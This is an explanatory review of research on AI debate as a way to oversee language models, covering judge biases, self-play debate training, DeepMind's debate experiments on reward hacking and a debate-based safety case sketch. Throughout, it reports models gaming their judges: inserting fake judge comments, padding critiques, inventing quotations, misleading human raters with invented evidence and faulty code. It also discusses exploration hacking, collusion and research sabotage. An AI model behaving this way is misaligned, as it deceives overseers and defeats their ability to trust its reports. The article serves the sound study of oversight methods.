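On logic and code, debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings, by 14 to 16 points, although the gain on code fell to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. With mathematics included, they count debate as successful in five of eight pairings. One of these successes, gpt-oss on mathematics, is doubtful because the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution as it did with debate. Debate only avoided the harm done by the consultant's extra speeches.

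Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped under two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held for the gpt-oss judge on code. It checked the solution itself in most of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in fewer than a third when it also heard a critic. The first condition may also not have held for the larger model judges that Carro and colleagues tested.

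Even a judge that benefited seems to have relied heavily on the critic. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop reflects harder problems, but the researchers concluded that the judge was probably just agreeing with the critic much of the time. That is harmless with an honest critic, but the experiment does not show what would happen with a dishonest one, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and had no reason to mislead anyone.

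A commenter whom the authors address as Julian, apparently Julian Michael, raised this objection below the post, saying the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and not like adversarial debate. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it rewards judges who say yes and no about equally often. The authors replied with plain accuracy figures, on which debate still beat consultancy by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five successful pairings.

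The rebuttals added no measurable benefit, and in the successful pairings a single critique came within two points of a full debate. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one. These results fit poorly with the 2018 proposal, in which a long exchange narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it. But none of these debaters had been trained to debate, and training might teach a model to use rebuttals better.

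### Position, length and the last word

Khan and colleagues tested for the length bias that Ornes mentions by asking debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, preferred the longer ones. The researchers therefore rejected any argument outside a narrow range of lengths, so this bias cannot explain their main result.

Model judges also changed their verdicts when the researchers swapped the positions of the two answers. GPT-3.5 was affected most, but GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its decision while remaining more than 98% confident. Khan and colleagues therefore had model judges read every debate in both orders. Kenton and colleagues found that position bias was often stronger in debate than in the other conditions, but reading both orders left average accuracy unchanged, so they considered it enough to randomise the order.

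In the article, Kenton also warns that models respond to "inconsequential features such as which debater had the last word". But Kenton's team had found no significant difference in accuracy between debates in which both sides wrote at once and debates in which the second speaker could answer the first. A last-word advantage could still exist, because its effects on average accuracy would largely cancel out if the last speaker were right half the time.

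In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) counted wins instead. When debaters took turns, their judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, significantly favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. People may favour the first speaker. In the detective debates that Liu and colleagues left unmanipulated, human judges were right 75% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, although the difference may again come from the four stories. When both sides write at the same time, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, neither gets the last word.

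### Questions without a right answer

Wachter says in the article that the results may hold for mathematics, but that other questions are complicated, grey or need nuance. The researchers deliberately chose questions with clear answers because they need an answer key to calculate judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous.

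Ambiguous questions led to wrong verdicts even in tests with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues examined twelve wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it to suit its answer. People don't usually check their questions for ambiguity before asking them, so dishonest debaters would probably have more chances to do this outside the laboratory.

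In 2025, Carro and colleagues addressed the objection with 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Because no answer could be marked false, they defined lying as arguing against one's own belief. They took a model's belief to be the position it chose most often when asked five times, and dropped any question on which rewording changed a model's position. Four models then debated one another.

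All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. The researchers see this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told what the models believed, it rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. When the models were told that the judge disagreed with them and could pick which side to argue, they tended to pick the judge's side over their own.

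A simpler possible explanation for the result on persuasiveness is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. Language models learn from similar data and may share many moral opinions. If they do, a debater defending its own belief would usually also be defending the judge's. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers inferred that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. Without an answer key, they could not tell whether the debates had improved its verdicts.

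## Training models to win debates

The language models in the experiments described so far were not trained to win debates, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and training is a harder test of the judge. A judge may cope with untrained debaters because they rarely find its weaknesses, but a model rewarded for each verdict it wins will repeat whatever worked. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for a model raising its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

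*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary training can have this effect on human judges. The researchers trained small models to answer questions from QuALITY and to write programs, with rewards designed to imitate human ratings. Evaluators, who had a few minutes per item and no opposing debater to point out flaws, then approved more of the models' work, although it was hardly more accurate. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of the answers before and 65.1% after. For programs, the figure rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tended to run.

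### Debaters trained on hidden stories

Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt to train debaters in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The debaters were versions of Claude 2, and the judge could not see the story. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing the other's, and its reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured its answer. Training made the debaters more convincing, but this did not make the judge noticeably more accurate. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% only because Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers.

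Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) got a clearer result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, which first learned to imitate earlier debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge, with two turns per side. At each turn, one debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the debate from both. A speech's reward was the judge's expected confidence in that debater's answer at the end, estimated from the debates that followed the speech. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct. Training made the model more likely to write the higher-scoring speech of each pair.

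The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time, so it could not be right in more than 78% of cases. This weakness is known as sycophancy, and Quanta Magazine illustrates it with Michael's example of a model that gives in to a user and accepts that two plus two is five. Sycophancy does less damage in a debate because the judge hears both sides, so correcting it made consultancy a tougher baseline.

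Self-play raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training also made consultants more persuasive, with the judge accepting their answers 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. Ornes covers the study in one sentence, correctly saying that training debaters to win "further increased" the ability of non-expert judges to recognise the truth. However, the judge was a language model, and the gain is measured against the same small debater before self-play, not against the two earlier studies in the article.

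To find out where debate's advantage came from, Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger forms of consultancy. The figures are averages over all stages of training.

| Condition | What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, who was right half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose results the researchers averaged | 72% |
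| Double consultancy | The same two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who could reply to each other | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate came from the judge hearing a case for each answer, without rebuttal. Rebuttal may not explain the other two either, since the judge did just as well with one-turn debates, in which neither side can reply.

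Having an opponent seems to have been more useful during training. When each model gets only one turn, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge, and only the models' training differs. In the second half of training, the judge was still more accurate with the models trained to debate, although the difference at the last stage was not significant. Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training, while consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves. Debaters' performance with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their performance with GPT-4o, which was not used in training. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they were learning what worked on one particular judge.

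These results come from a task that depends largely on finding the right quotation. They do not show whether training also helps when the judge can see everything and has to follow the reasoning.

### Mathematics with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. They used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model played both the generator, Alice, which wrote a solution, and the critic, Bob, which argued that the solution was wrong.

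The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share, so if six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. During this training, the researchers used the answer key only for measurement. For comparison, they trained one model in the same way without Bob, and another with the answer key in place of the judge.

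Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, Alice's accuracy levelled off and stayed there, and the judge's agreement with the answer key held roughly steady for much longer.

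The paper's headline figure is that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. On problems held out from training, accuracy peaked at 72.63% without a critic, 74.74% with one and 77.30% with the answer key. The share of the gap recovered is therefore

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

The gain is about two percentage points, and the top figure comes from a single training run. The researchers treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes the higher peak look more certain than it is.

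Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the peak, with good reason. Finding the peak requires an answer key, and developers would want debate mainly for tasks that have none. On those tasks, they could not tell when a model trained without a critic started getting worse. But slower learning may explain some of the stability. The researchers cut the learning rate by three-quarters for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions, so she had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps.

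Giving the judge a second solution did not work as a substitute for a critic. Alice hacked the judge faster when it had to choose the better of two solutions than when it saw only one, perhaps because two attempts by the same model can contain the same mistake or trick. Arnesen and colleagues found a benefit in seeing both sides, but their consultants had to defend opposing answers.

Kenton and colleagues also found that hacking carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. When they trained on only a fifth of the data, the model that learned from the answer key did much worse on unseen problems than on familiar ones. The gap was far smaller for the model that learned from the judge. They think this is because tricks that fool the judge tend to work on any question, while a mathematical method works only on some.

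### Why the critiques had to be short

The critic, Bob, also hacked the judge. In preliminary experiments without a length limit, his critiques grew longer and longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper.

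The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for exceeding the limit. All three limits kept training stable, but they may not leave Bob enough room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debate training will probably end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

Even with the limits, Bob was not an honest critic. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because his reward depended on Alice losing. Some of his objections were to steps that Alice had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also describe critiques that used bold and capital letters to demand that the judge reject an answer over a "catastrophic" flaw. They can accept a critic that lies,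 because after training they keep only Alice's first answer, but they worry that tricks may crowd out real objections.

Letting Alice reply to the critic made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped a weaker one. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words. Adding a critic improved this judge's accuracy, and adding Alice's reply improved it further, almost to the level the normal judge reached with a critic alone. This is the best evidence so far that rebuttals can help once debaters have trained, but it is not clear why they helped. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and both debaters used accusations and capital letters.

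Another test suggests that the judge limited what debate could achieve. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or seldom changed.

A concurrent experiment with similar rules was less reassuring. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, which solved problems from an easier math dataset, and the weaker of its two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution, then condemned it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

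Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of problems. The other team's Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems and judge solutions to them, which Kenton and colleagues think is why that team had to handicap it by cutting its reasoning short. Their own model still had much to learn in both roles. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the limits on critique length may explain at least as much. The other experiment allowed critiques several times as long as DeepMind's 150 words, and DeepMind's critic also came to dominate when its length was not limited.

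The proposer can improve even while the critic misleads the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, points out that training can work with inaccurate verdicts as long as the reward is informative on average. If a harsh critique lowers every solution's score by about the same amount, correct solutions still score higher than wrong ones.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to compare debate rules. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. The researchers could simulate stronger or weaker pressure on each player separately by picking the best of up to 20 solutions and the most damaging of up to 10 critiques. This method is cheaper than training, but the debaters' text alone still cost about $500 per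 question. The main experiment covered 28 questions.

On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy, but adding a critic prevented this. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and on visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where giving the solver more room to think worked better than debate. An ordinary critic seemed to provide nearly all the benefit of critique. Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference on any of the three tasks, although the researchers warn that their estimates were too noisy to rule out a small effect.

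DeepMind's preliminary experiments suggest that competition between two learning players, which is central to the 2018 proposal, is necessary. When Alice trained against a critic that did not learn, she did no better than without one, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that Alice and the critic have to train together.

Both findings may be right, because selection and training work differently. Best-of-N sampling only chooses among solutions the model would already write, one question at a time. In training, Alice can find a trick that works against a fixed critic on one problem and then use it on all the others. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect such tricks and plans to compare it with full training runs.

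### What a safety argument would need

A training method can prevent reward hacking in an experiment without showing that the resulting model is safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else a developer would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims:

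1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could win more often by behaving differently.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. While the company uses the agent, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

DeepMind's experiment offers some evidence on the first claim. The researchers matched each version of Alice against earlier and later versions of Bob, and found no consistent improvement in either after about 40% of training. This is consistent with convergence, but also with the debaters holding back, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. A model might, for example, never use a strong counterargument in order to keep people from learning of it, so training would never reinforce that argument. Buhl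 and colleagues do not know how to rule this out and regard it as a major gap. Brown-Cohen and Kenton similarly warn that debaters that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

The second claim requires rules that defeat obfuscated arguments and judges without large systematic errors, such as the preference for length that Bob exploited. The sketch also defines honesty as giving correct answers. DeepMind's best debate-trained model failed to meet that standard on about a quarter of the problems. Most of those failures probably occurred because the mathematics was difficult, since the model trained on the answer key also failed on 23%.

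To support the third claim, the company would keep training the agent on debates about its work while the agent is in use. This training can correct a growing error rate only if the first errors do little harm, which is why the fourth claim matters. If ρ is the most damage a single decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the next round of training, then ρk must be small compared with what is at stake. Buhl and colleagues imagine an agent that works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and sends out a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre.

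Harm could still build up across many acceptable answers. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau gave the example of a model that gives only reasonable responses but systematically steers researchers away from a research direction it knows about. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the model to coordinate its answers in this way, but copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

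Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It also covers only low-stakes uses, and they expect that uses of the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be low-stakes. A few wrong decisions by such a system could do serious harm before further training could correct it.
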